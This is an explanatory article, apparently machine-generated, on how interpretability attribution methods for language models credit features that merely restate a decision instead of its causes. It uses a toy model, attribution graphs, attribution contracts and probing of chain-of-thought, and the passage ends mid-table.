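# Features that restate a model's decision: how attribution mistakes them for causes, and how to detect and correct it

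## Decisions, features and attribution: the terms and a small example

Feature attribution methods rank the parts of a machine learning model by how much each contributed to a given output. In a language model, these parts are features, which are patterns of internal activity that researchers can attach a meaning to, such as "Texas" or "expressions of sadness". People who check AI systems use these rankings to learn why a model gave a particular answer. The rankings can mislead them when the top feature is active only because the model has already reached its answer. Such a feature restates the answer, so a reader who mistakes it for the cause learns nothing about why the model gave that answer.

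Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced this computation and drew it as a graph of features. The last group of features before the answer promotes the token "Austin", and they labelled it "say Austin". Analysts usually start from the final output and look for the nodes that influence it most, as the LessWrong post *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes, so they are likely to find "say Austin" early. If an analyst stops there, the explanation is that the model answered "Austin" because a feature that promotes "Austin" was active. That explanation is true, but it would be just as true if the model had memorised the whole sentence in training or had guessed.

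A better explanation lies further back in the same graph. The word "capital" activates a "say a capital" group, "Dallas" activates a "Texas" group, and both feed "say Austin". To test this, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features that they had found with a prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". So the answer depended in large part on the state, which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, although a shortcut ran alongside the two-step route. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports corresponding steps in a different model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. This is a favourable case, since Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

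### From tokens to logits

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer does two things. Attention moves information from one token position to another, and a block of artificial neurons, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately. Both add their results to what is already there, so the vector at any position is a running sum:

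rᵢ = rᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ + mᵢ

Here rᵢ is the vector after layer i, aᵢ is what attention added and mᵢ is what the MLP added. The numbers in any of these vectors are activations of the model.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into logits, one raw score for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities, and the software picks a token, often the most likely one. It appends that token to the text and repeats the process for the next one. From then on the new token is an input like any other, which causes considerable trouble later on.

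### Features, and what an attribution score measures

A feature is a direction or unit inside the model whose activation researchers can read and give a meaning. Single neurons make poor features in many cases, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A common remedy is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites the model's activations as a sum of a few features out of a very large stock:

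activation ≈ constant + Σ (strength of feature i) × (direction of feature i)

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any one token, which makes the sum readable. The SAEs accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. The Dallas graph uses a related method, described in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), which replaces the MLP neurons with more readable features and traces the connections in this replacement model. The graph is therefore a hypothesis about the original model, and swapping Texas for California tested that hypothesis in the original model.

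*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) separates what a feature reads, the activity that switches it on, from what it writes, the change it makes to the running sum once it is on. The usual way to label a feature is to collect the texts on which it fires most strongly, which covers only what it reads. The difference between reading and writing matters most towards the end of the network. In Llama 3.1 8B, Liu and Deng found that hardly any features in the first layers promote a coherent set of output tokens, while over half do in the last layers. *ADAG* (2026), a system for labelling neurons automatically, accordingly uses one prompt to describe what activates a neuron and another to describe the continuations it contributes to.

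An attribution score estimates how much one output depended on one feature. In the version that Templeton and colleagues use, it approximates how much the logit difference between the chosen token and an alternative would fall if the feature were off at that position. Ablation measures this directly by removing the feature's activation and running the model again. Because ablation takes one run per feature, attribution serves as a faster substitute, and the two correlated at 0.8 in Templeton and colleagues' case studies. Two other common interventions are patching, which replaces a feature's activation with its value from another run, and steering, which adds to the activation.

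Scores of this kind sometimes identify the reasons for a decision. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, and compared "Sacramento" with "Albany" as answers. The five features with the largest effect represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. All are plausible steps toward the answer, and none is a feature for saying "Sacramento". But they call the example somewhat cherry-picked, and on some other prompts the top features "mainly related to the model output". They suspect that in those cases most of the relevant computation happened before or after the middle layer, which their study focused on. If so, whether a ranking shows reasons or restatements depends partly on which layer the analyst examines.

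The score does not distinguish the two. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, makes a similar point about input attribution, which indicates the inputs that matter for a prediction but not necessarily how the model uses them.

### Outcome and decision

The outcome is whatever we want to explain, such as a token, an answer or a refusal. The decision is the internal state that determines which outcome follows. A feature is upstream if it causally precedes the decision and downstream if it comes after. In the Dallas example, "Texas" is upstream, and "say Austin" is most naturally read as downstream.

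The order of causes need not match the order of layers or words. Lindsey and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku write a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were already active on the line break, before the model had produced any of that line. Steering them there changed the probability of the final word, while steering at other positions had no effect. The model had largely fixed the rhyme in this poem several words before writing it, so a feature that fires on "starving" may be an effect of the decision even though it comes before "rabbit" in the text. The researchers found such planned words in only about half the poems they examined.

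"Decision" is also a simplification. No single component of a language model is dedicated to making decisions, and a choice may form gradually over several layers. Sorting features into upstream and downstream therefore requires a cut-off, a layer and token position after which a feature no longer counts as a possible cause. How to choose a good cut-off is a separate problem.

### Three kinds of restating feature

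A restating feature is one that the decision sets and that nearly repeats the outcome. The three kinds differ in what they do after the decision.

An output feature carries the decision to the output. "Say Austin" is the standard example:

> "Dallas" and "capital" → decision for Austin → "say Austin" → the token "Austin"

An output feature does cause the output. Liu and Deng tested this in Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma-2-9B, using features whose weights tie them to a coherent set of tokens. They switched off one feature at a time and measured the change in the logit of its main token, then did the same with a comparison feature of matched size that fired at the same position. The token-promoting feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of the pairs, depending on the layer, and usually by a wide margin. An attribution method that gives "say Austin" a high score is therefore right about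 the output. It is a mistake, though, to read that score as explaining why the decision was Austin rather than Houston or Sacramento.

A feature that promotes a token while several candidates are still competing may help the model choose, rather than restate a choice already made. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) describes a prompt about an Academy Award on which a small model, Gemma-2-2B, had groups of features for several award categories active at once.

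A by-product feature records the decision and does not act on the output. Imagine that once the model has settled on Austin, a feature for "a Texan city comes next" switches on, and that nothing in the rest of the computation uses it:

> "Dallas" and "capital" → decision for Austin → the token "Austin"
>
> decision for Austin → "a Texan city comes next" → no effect on the token

Ablating this feature would change nothing, so an accurate ablation score would be zero. A method based on correlation can still rank it highest. A probe, which is a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations, would show that the feature predicts the answer very well. It is hard to tell how common by-products are, but Barez and colleagues warn that many of the features SAEs extract may be non-causal or illusory.

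A prefix feature fires because the model is processing text that it has already generated. Suppose a model refuses a request and has so far written "I cannot". A feature for the wording of refusals now responds to those two words and helps to produce the next ones:

> harmful request → decision to refuse → "I cannot" → "wording of a refusal" → "help with that"

The feature is a cause of the words "help with that", but not of the decision to refuse, which came before the words that activated the feature.

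*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) shows the same problem with attribution to tokens. A model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The words "Le chien est" help to predict "noir", so a method that scores all the preceding text will credit them, even though the meaning of "noir" comes from "black". In Nguyen's test of 120 factual questions on an open model, OLMoE-1B-7B, the model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the attribution and the question received 25%. Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for concluding from such figures that the prompt hardly mattered. The scores are correct for the next token, given everything before it. They are the wrong measure only for finding out what in the prompt led to the answer.

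An explanation can contain many restatements of a decision and almost no reasons for it. Patel and colleagues had a language model sort the features in attribution graphs into named groups. The procedure found the intermediate state or country on 97 of 100 prompts like the one about Dallas, but it did far worse on about 200 addition problems. Of the 1,885 groups it produced there, 65% named surface tokens such as a digit or the plus sign, 29% amounted to "say a number", and only 12, or about 1%, named a step of arithmetic, although earlier work had shown that such steps exist inside language models. The labels still did well on automated tests of whether each group was coherent, so the coherence of an explanation is weak evidence that it contains a reason.

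An overseer who finds "say Austin" at the top of the attribution list and trains the model to suppress it may stop the word from appearing, but whatever led the model to it stays in place and may come out in another form. Nguyen gives the example of a summary that contains an invented fact. Depending on how an engineer reads the attribution, they will look for the problem either in the model's decoding or in a passage of the source document. Monitoring is also affected, because an alarm tied to a restating feature goes off only after the model has made its choice. With a prefix feature, the model has already produced part of the text by then.

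### A toy model

Nobody fully knows what causes a real language model's decisions, so it is hard to tell when a ranking is wrong. A six-variable model avoids this problem because its equations define the causes.

| Variable | Definition | Role | Value in the case to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | standard normal | evidence | 1 |
| B | standard normal, independent of A | evidence | 1 |
| D | A + 0.5B | decision | 1.5 |
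| R | D + noise | output feature | 1.5 |
| S | D + noise | by-product feature | 1.5 |
| Y | 2R + 0.2A | output score | 3.2 |

A "standard normal" variable follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The noise terms in R and S are independent of each other and of the evidence, and each has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. This noise is small compared with the spread of the decision D, so R and S each have a correlation of about 0.996 with D. In the case to explain, both noise terms happen to be zero.

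Y represents a logit. Most of its value comes through R, as most of the contribution to "Austin" might come through "say Austin". The term 0.2A is a small path from the evidence to the output that bypasses the decision, much like the shortcut in the Dallas graph. S does not appear in the equation for Y. The toy model has no prefix feature because it produces a single output and never takes its own text as input.

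The equation for D determines the correct explanation for the decision's value of 1.5. Relative to a baseline of zero, A contributed 1, B contributed 0.5, and R and S contributed nothing.

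## How attribution scores come to favour features that restate the outcome

Commonly used attribution scores rank the toy model's variables incorrectly. The table shows the values that four of them assign.

| Score | A (evidence) | B (evidence) | R (output feature) | S (by-product) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the decision (the correct answer) | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Correlation with Y | 0.907 | 0.412 | 0.999 | 0.992 |
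| Direct attribution to Y | 0.2 | 0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Total effect on Y | 2.2 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Influence in an attribution graph | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.94 | 0 |

The rows use different units, so only the order within a row matters. R comes first in every row except the correct one, but for a different reason each time.

### Correlation and probe weights

The simplest way to rank features is to run the model on many inputs and measure how closely each feature's activation follows the outcome:

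correlation of X and Y = covariance of X and Y ÷ (standard deviation of X × standard deviation of Y)

R scores 0.999 because Y is nearly a multiple of it. S scores 0.992, although nothing in the model reads it, because R and S both copy D with very little noise. A, the larger of the two real causes, scores only 0.907 because Y also varies with B. The same tends to happen wherever a decision depends on several considerations. Each consideration accounts for only part of the variation in the outcome, while a feature that the decision sets reflects all of them. An accurate copy of the decision therefore usually correlates with the outcome better than any single consideration does.

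Probe weights behave a little differently. A linear probe that predicts Y from A, B, R and S recovers the true equation, with a weight of 2 on R, 0.2 on A and zero on B and S. S gets no weight because R predicts Y better. In practice, though, researchers rarely have every relevant feature. A probe fitted only to A and S puts a weight of 1.92 on S and 0.28 on A. S, the by-product, then gets the credit for the missing feature B and most of the credit for A.

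Experiments on small specialised models show that a good probe result implies little about whether the model uses the information the probe finds. *Explaining the Explainer* (Van Breda and Acar, 2026) studied a transformer that takes in numerical data and writes an equation to fit it. The researchers searched for sets of components that are enough to produce an operator such as "sin", then trained probes on components inside and outside those sets. Probe accuracy was high in both groups. It was somewhat higher inside the sets, but the difference was rarely statistically significant.

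Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, trained a two-layer transformer to sort elliptic curves, a kind of object in number theory, into two classes. Konda then ranked the 512 neurons of the last layer by how well each separates the classes, and again by how heavily the model's output weights draw on each. A probe on the top 20 neurons scored 0.992 for the first ranking and 0.956 for the second, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Probes on the very shortest lists from the second ranking scored close to chance. So the neurons that best separate the classes are not the ones the model relies on most to choose between them.

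Ranking features by association has a further weakness in language models, where particular words often accompany a behaviour. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examined top-ranked "reasoning" features and found that between 30% and 78% of them depended heavily on particular tokens, depending on the combination of model, layer and dataset. A list of reasoning features can therefore consist largely of features for words that appear in reasoning texts.

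### Direct logit attribution

Each token in the vocabulary has a readout direction, and its logit measures how far the model's final vector points that way. Since the final vector is a running sum, an analyst can split the logit into one contribution per feature:

direct contribution of feature i to token t = (strength of feature i) × (direction of feature i · readout direction of t)

The dot stands for the inner product, which is large when the two directions align. The model rescales the final vector before the readout, and analysts usually treat that scale as fixed. The score takes little compute to calculate, and the contributions of all the components and input embeddings add up to the logit. In the toy model, the equation for Y gives scores of 3.0 for R, 0.2 for A, and zero for B, even though B supplied a third of the decision.

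B scores zero because the score leaves out any effect a feature has through other features. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) formally defines a unit's direct effect as the change in the output when that unit changes and all others keep their values, and its total effect as the change when the others are free to respond. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that reading a vector through the readout directions measures the direct effect but cannot measure effects that pass through other units.

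Using direct logit attribution to rank output features is close to circular. An analyst labels a feature "say Austin" because its direction promotes the token "Austin", and the method ranks features by how much they promote that token. The "Texas" group in the Dallas example receives some attribution for its direct connections to the answer, which Lindsey and colleagues found, but none for its effect through "say Austin".

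A restating feature can also receive a negative score. Lindsey and colleagues noticed features in late layers that activate just before a likely token and make that token less likely, including one that lowers the probability of "Austin" when it is the likely next word. They suspect that such features regulate the model's confidence, but are unsure. If an analyst ranks features by the absolute size of their scores, these features can appear alongside "say Austin" near the top of the list.

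The score also favours late layers. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) reports that a transformer does most of its computation in directions that do not correspond to tokens, and writes its prediction into token directions only in the last few layers. In Konda's two-layer model, the last MLP contributed 3.2 times as much to the output as the first. But a feature's late position does not prove that it only restates the decision. The most discriminating neuron in that last layer weights its inputs almost exactly as in a formula that number theorists use to guess the class of a curve, so this layer computes much of the decision. A model this shallow has little room for a separate output stage.

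In a large model, a component's direct and total effects can differ widely. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) studied how DeepMind's language model Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions. It took the 45 components with the highest direct effect on the answer letter and measured the total effect of each by patching. The two with the highest direct effects had much smaller total effects. One attention head had a very large total effect, most of which passed through other heads that pick out the correct letter, so a list sorted by direct effect would have understated its importance.

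Researchers still draw causal conclusions from such lists. *HalluSAE* (2026), which describes a way to detect false statements by language models, scores each SAE feature by how far it pushes the wrong answer above the correct one, and keeps the top 100 out of 131,072. The paper calls these features "mechanistically responsible" for moving the output away from the facts, but the formula shows only that they promote the wrong token. A feature for saying the wrong name would score highly whatever had led the model to that name. Such a feature may well help to detect the error, but it does not explain why the model made it.

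#### How many components an attribution implicates

Attribution scores have also produced explanations too large to read. Oskin counted the individual neurons and attention channels needed to account for one predicted token. Scoring them by the absolute size of their direct contributions gave between 3,000 and 200,000 components, depending on the model. Most of these contributions cancel. Across eighteen models, the contributions against the predicted token added up to a median of seven times the net amount in its favour. When Oskin divided by the net amount instead, the count fell to dozens. In a model the size of GPT-2 small, 53 components carried 90% of a prediction, and eight were enough to produce it with every other component at that position set to zero.

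A short list is easier to read, but its components are still the ones that write the prediction. When Oskin traced their inputs all the way back, the set grew to between 1% and 3% of the model. The reasons for the prediction would have to be in that larger set.

Van Breda and Acar ran into a related problem in their equation-writing model. They use "direct logit attribution" to mean patching out one component at a time and recording the change in the logit, which is closer to a total effect than a direct one. To test the resulting ranking, they disabled every component and restored them in order of importance. Restoring the first 50 brought no improvement, and the model didn't perform properly until almost all of its components were back. Yet their search had found a set of 57 components that was enough to produce "sin". One-at-a-time scores can miss how components work together, so a ranking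 built from them is a poor guide to which components the model needs.

### Gradient times activation

To include indirect effects, a researcher can ablate or patch each feature in turn. Attribution patching, the faster substitute, estimates the result from the gradient, which is the slope of the output with respect to the activation. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) puts the two side by side:

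true effect = M(a + δ) − M(a)

estimated effect = δ · (gradient of M at a)

M is the output score, a is the feature's activation, and δ is the proposed change to that activation. If the change switches the feature off, the estimate is the negative of the gradient times the activation. *AtP* (2024) reports that two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to produce estimates for every component. The gradient runs back through all later layers, so the score approximates the feature's total effect on M.

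The estimate treats the model as linear near the current activation. The toy model is linear, so its estimates are exact: 3.0 for R, 2.2 for A, 1.0 for B and zero for S. Real models are nonlinear, and the errors can be large. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found only a weak relation between estimated and true effects on the connections it compared, with an R² of 0.27. However, the error may be concentrated in a few places. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the error in GPT-2.

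*Beyond Patching* (2026) explains that where the output is locally flat, the gradient is close to zero even if the component matters a great deal. This error is directly relevant to restating features because a decision that already has more than enough evidence is flat in this sense, since a small change in any one piece of evidence would not alter it.

A small change to the toy model makes this visible. Let the decision level off as the evidence mounts, so that D = tanh(2(A + 0.5B)), where tanh is a curve that flattens out near 1. Everything else stays the same, with A and B both at 1 and no noise. Three ways of scoring now give:

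| Score on the flattened model | A | B | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 0.24 | 0.02 | 1.99 |
| True effect of setting the variable to zero | 0.67 | 0.06 | 1.99 |
| Gradient averaged between zero and the actual evidence | 1.53 | 0.66 | 1.99 |

The gradient understates A's effect by almost two thirds, and nearly all of the effect it does capture comes through the small path that bypasses the decision. R lies beyond the flat part of the curve, so its score is exact. R's effect is actually about three times A's, but about eight times A's in the gradient estimate.

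The last row corresponds to integrated gradients, the remedy that *Beyond Patching* describes. This method averages the slope over a series of inputs between a comparison case and the actual one, so it includes the part of the curve where the evidence still made a difference. It restores most of the credit A and B are due, but R still ranks first.

The gradient can also overstate importance, as it did for one connection in the 2023 comparison. Curvature favours late features when the evidence is one-sided and the decision has saturated, but not in every case.

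### Why R ranks first even when the effects are correct

R stays at the top of the list even when effects are measured exactly, because it has the largest effect on the output. In the original, linear toy model, setting R to zero lowers Y by 3.0, setting A to zero lowers it by 2.2, and setting B to zero lowers it by 1.0.

R scores highest because nearly every path from the evidence to the output runs through it. Of the 3.0 that R passes on, 2.0 came from A and 1.0 from B. A also contributes 0.2 through the bypass, but that only brings its total to 2.2. The three effects add up to 6.2, almost twice the value of Y, because the same influence is counted once at its source and again at R. A ranked list of total effects therefore makes upstream and downstream features look like competing causes, even though the downstream feature is passing on influence it received from the upstream one.

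The list ranks features by their effect on the wrong target, Y, when the overseer wants to know what affected D. If we measure the effect on D instead, A scores 1, B scores 0.5, and both restating features score zero. This works in the toy model because we know which variable is the decision, but in a language model someone has to find it first.

R does not always score higher than A. If B is −1 instead of 1, the evidence conflicts and the decision is 0.5. R then contributes only 1.0 to the output because it carries the net result of the evidence, while A still contributes its full 2.2. Even with B at 1, A would score higher than R if its bypass had a weight above 1 rather than 0.2. A restating feature is thus most likely to rank first when the reasons all point the same way and reach the output almost entirely through it.

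### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph keeps the connections between features that a ranked list throws away. Each edge in the graphs of Ameisen and colleagues has a weight:

edge from s to t = (activation of s) × (virtual weight from s to t)

The virtual weight measures how strongly the direction that feature s writes matches the direction that feature t reads, summed over the paths between them that skip other features. The edges into a feature add up to its input. Blocking the gradient at the MLPs, which the features replace, keeps paths through other features out of the weight. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) uses the same approach on pieces of a model's weights, because an ordinary derivative mixes direct and indirect influence.

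A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it. They take the absolute value of each edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If N is the table of rescaled edges, the influence of one node on another over paths of every length is:

influence = N + N² + N³ + …

They then keep the nodes that together account for about 80% of the influence on the output, which cuts the number of nodes by roughly a factor of ten. On a sample of 20 prompts, this influence measure predicted the effect of ablating a feature better than the feature's direct edge to the output did.

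We can apply the same formula to the toy model. R supplies 3.0 of the 3.2 that reaches Y, so its influence is 0.94. D has the same influence, because everything that R receives comes from D. A's influence is two thirds of that plus its bypass, or 0.69, and B's is 0.31. S has no outgoing edges, so it scores zero. At the 80% threshold, pruning would keep R and D and remove A and B, the two pieces of evidence. Four nodes are far too few to test the pruning rule fairly, but a node that all paths share is the last to be pruned, while many small reasons can each fall below the threshold.

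In real graphs enough usually survives to be useful. Ameisen and colleagues gave an 18-layer research model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and the model completed the acronym with "DAG". Near the output they found a "say DAG" feature group. A list sorted by direct effect would probably have put it first. The graph also contains what feeds that group. In simplified form:

The word "Digital" activates a feature for saying D in first place, "Analytics" activates one for saying A in second place, and "Group" activates one for saying G in third place. All three features feed into a "say DAG" feature, which leads to the token "DAG".

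Other features represented that the text was in the middle of an acronym and that an N had already been written. When the researchers suppressed the features for one of the three words, the features for that word's initial weakened too. Suppressing the features for either "Digital" or "Analytics" also weakened a group of "say DA_" features. The model had assembled the acronym from its parts, a real explanation that could have turned out to be false.

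The graph contains both the output feature and its causes, which is the best reply to the worry that attribution only returns restatements. The high score of "say DAG" is not a problem if the analyst starts there and follows the edges backwards. A ranked list doesn't show which features are causes and which is the output feature.

#### Where the backward path breaks

The reply holds only to the extent that the graph is complete. Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention patterns fixed at their values on the prompt, so their graphs show what information the model moved between positions but not why it moved it. In the graph for the acronym example, "National" has almost no influence on the answer. The researchers suspect that it acts mainly by changing where the model attends, which the graph does not include.

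For some prompts this removes the whole explanation. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly chose option B when asked in what year World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as the options. In the graph, a feature for tokens that follow "(b)" leads to a "say B" feature and on to the answer. Both features restate the answer, and nothing in the graph explains how the model knew that 1945 was right. Ameisen and colleagues later found three features that seem to fire on the correct option, and interventions showed that these play a crucial role. They guess that the features steer attention towards the right letter.

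The features most likely to be missed in this way may be in the middle layers. Liu and Deng used the weights to measure how strongly each SAE feature affects what the next attention layer attends to. In the models they studied, this effect was strongest in the middle layers. A feature can direct attention without promoting any recognisable token, so neither its top tokens nor its edges in a graph would show what it does.

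Reconstruction error also leaves gaps in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues asked the model for malware, disguising the request with scrambled spelling and capital letters, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, which represent activity that the features fail to capture. The refusal features were in the graph, but the researchers could not trace where they came from.

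The edges are also approximations. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studied SAEs that keep a fixed number of features active at each position. Switching off one feature changed which features were active in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases, but standard graphs are computed as if the active set stayed the same. On a small model, Pythia-70M, the standard graph's median error in predicting the change was 0.739, on a scale where 0 is exact and 1 is no better than predicting no change. When Li recomputed which features were active as part of the prediction, the error fell to 0.121, but that version did worse at predicting the model's output on a grammar task. The problem is smaller in an SAE that keeps every feature with a positive score, where features that switched on or off accounted for only 5% of the change.

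### Input and output scores

An analyst who has only a list of features can still screen it for likely output features. Two scores from *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) can help, although they were designed for another purpose. Both start from the 20 tokens that a feature's direction promotes most.

The input score compares these tokens with the text that switches the feature on:

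input score = share of the tokens on which the feature fires most strongly that are among its 20 promoted tokens

A high score means that the feature mainly detects words in the text. The output score comes from an intervention. Arad and colleagues give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", and amplify the feature strongly. They then take whichever of the 20 tokens the model ranks highest and compute:

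P = (1 − rank of that token ÷ size of the vocabulary) × probability of that token

output score = P with the feature amplified − P without it

A high output score means that the feature makes the model say the tokens it appears to promote. In one of the paper's examples, a layer 8 feature fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. Amplifying it does not make the model bring up the topic in any sensible way. Another example is a layer 22 feature that promotes "hair" and has an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. With the right amount of amplification, the model writes fluent sentences about a girl's hair.

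Arad and colleagues computed both scores for 100 random features in every layer of Google's Gemma-2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. In the first half of the network, output scores were near zero and input scores tended to be high. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Features in the layers between, where one might expect to find intermediate steps such as "Texas", scored low on both. Few features scored high on both.

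Arad and colleagues wanted to improve steering. To make a model talk about a topic, researchers usually amplify a feature that fires on texts about that topic. When Arad and colleagues kept only features with high output scores, the model produced about twice as many topic words on average. Keeping the same number of features at random did not produce this gain. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, their filtered features scored two to three times as high as the published results for SAEs. Part of that gap comes from differences in the test, because their own rerun without a filter also beat the published results. Compared with that rerun, filtering raised the score by 86% in one layer and 21% in another.

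A high output score means that a feature reliably makes the model say certain words. This makes the feature useful for steering, but for an overseer the score is a warning. If the model has just said those words and the feature tops the attribution list, it may well rank there only because it helped put an already chosen answer into words. Such a feature can be one of the worst for explaining the output, even if it is the best for changing it.

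Reading output features straight from the weights takes much less compute than intervening, but Liu and Deng's results show that it is riskier in some models than in others. In Llama 3.1 8B, token-promoting features are concentrated in the later layers, and the weights separate early from late features well. In the Gemma-2 models, features that appear to promote tokens are common in the early and late layers and rarer in the middle. These models use the same vectors to read tokens in and to write them out, so a feature that only recognises a word also appears to promote it. A screen based on weights would therefore wrongly flag many early features in Gemma-2, whereas Arad and colleagues' output score stays near zero for them.

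Neither method catches every restating feature. A by-product such as S does not affect the output, so its output score would be near zero and it would pass the screen. Using a neutral opening is also a limitation, because it shows what a feature does when forced on, but not whether the feature became active before or after the model had settled on its answer to a particular prompt.

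## Setting the cut-off: when the decision is made and which features may count as its causes

Because attribution scores do not separate the causes of a decision from its effects, the evaluator has to do so. Before computing any score, they should write down the outcome, the alternative to contrast it with, the cut-off, and the features eligible to receive credit.

The features that explain an answer can change with the alternative it is compared to. To explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Austin" rather than "Sacramento", attribution should credit "Dallas" and the Texas features, because the word "capital" supports both cities equally. To explain why it answered "Austin" rather than "Houston", attribution should credit "capital", because the Texas features support both cities.

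The choice of eligible features matters just as much. In the toy model, R ranks first if it is eligible. If only A and B are eligible, they rank in the right order, A first and B second, even when the score still measures the effect on the output Y. An analyst who makes these choices after seeing the scores can get whichever explanation they expected.

The order of computation rules out some features as causes. Suppose the decision is in place at layer 15 of the last prompt token. Attention uses only the current and earlier tokens, and each layer takes its input from the layer below, so a feature on a prompt token can affect that decision only if it is in a lower layer. A feature in layer 20 comes too late, even if it is on the first word of the prompt. Once the model is generating text, a feature in the last layer can still affect any later decision, by helping to choose a word that the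 model then reads as input.

### The Attribution Contract

Nguyen proposes that every attribution should come with a "contract" that specifies the score, what the method holds fixed, the output to explain, the process that generated it, and the eligible features. The alternative belongs in the score, for example as a difference between two logits. Three contracts apply to ordinary language models:

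| Contract | Score | Held fixed | Eligible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local next-token | log-probability of one token | nothing | prompt and the model's earlier output |
| Prompt-conditioned | log-probability of one token | earlier output | prompt |
| Span-level | sum of the log-probabilities of all tokens in a passage | the passage | prompt |

Text that the method holds fixed stays unchanged in the model's input but receives no credit. Under the prompt-conditioned contract, the scores therefore add up to the prompt's contribution given the words already written, which can be less than the prompt's total influence.

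The self-attribution fallacy means reading scores from the local contract as if they came from the prompt-conditioned one. Nguyen computed the 29% for the model's own earlier tokens and the 25% for the question under the local contract, using integrated gradients on Natural Questions with answers of up to 16 tokens. The system prompt received another 10%, and the remaining 36% went to chat-formatting tokens, much of it to the marker that opens the text, which has no content.

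Excluding the model's own tokens removed their 29% share and also reordered the prompt tokens. The two rankings had a rank correlation of 0.63, and their top fives overlapped by 0.56 on average, so about two of the five top tokens changed. This is probably because integrated gradients averages over a path from a blank input to the actual one. Under the local contract, that path gradually introduces the model's own words along with the prompt, whereas under the prompt-conditioned contract they are present from the start.

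Keeping everything eligible but scoring the token's log-probability instead of its logit changed the ranking slightly more, with a correlation of 0.57. The treatment of earlier output is therefore only one of several choices that affect this method's rankings. The local scores also did well at their own task. When Nguyen deleted tokens in order of attribution, the ranking beat random orderings for 91% of the target tokens.

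The prompt-conditioned contract also has a drawback. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, point out that scores restricted to the prompt's direct influence omit any influence that reaches the answer through intermediate text. Suppose a prompt contains two facts, X and Y. The model first writes an intermediate result that depends 90% on X and 10% on Y. Its final answer then depends 80% on that result and 20% directly on Y. A prompt-only score attributes the answer entirely to Y. If we trace the influence back through the intermediate result, X receives 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and Y receives 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28.

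Walker and Ewetz do this for whole texts by adding up influence over paths of every length, as attribution graphs do for features. Their method improved scores on faithfulness tests by up to 40% on average. It discards negative influences and treats the rest as linear, so it simplifies how influence flows.

Reasoning that the model wrote before it decided may have caused the decision, while reasoning it wrote afterwards can only restate or justify it. The evaluator therefore needs to find where in the token sequence the model decided to determine which of its words may count as causes.

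### Answers that a probe can read before any reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested whether the answer is already present before the reasoning starts. They gave five small instruction-tuned models four sets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence about history contains an anachronism. They recorded the activations at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", the last token before the model's own text. On 500 training questions, they took the average activation when the model went on to answer yes and subtracted the average when it went on to answer no. They then used the resulting direction as a probe on 500 new questions.

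They also tested how much the answers depended on the reasoning. For 50 correct answers per model and task, they replaced the reasoning with three dots or edited it to point to the wrong answer. The ranges below cover the five models.

| Task | Probe AUC before reasoning | Answers changed by removing the reasoning | Answers changed by misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
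| Social norms | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports plausibility | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

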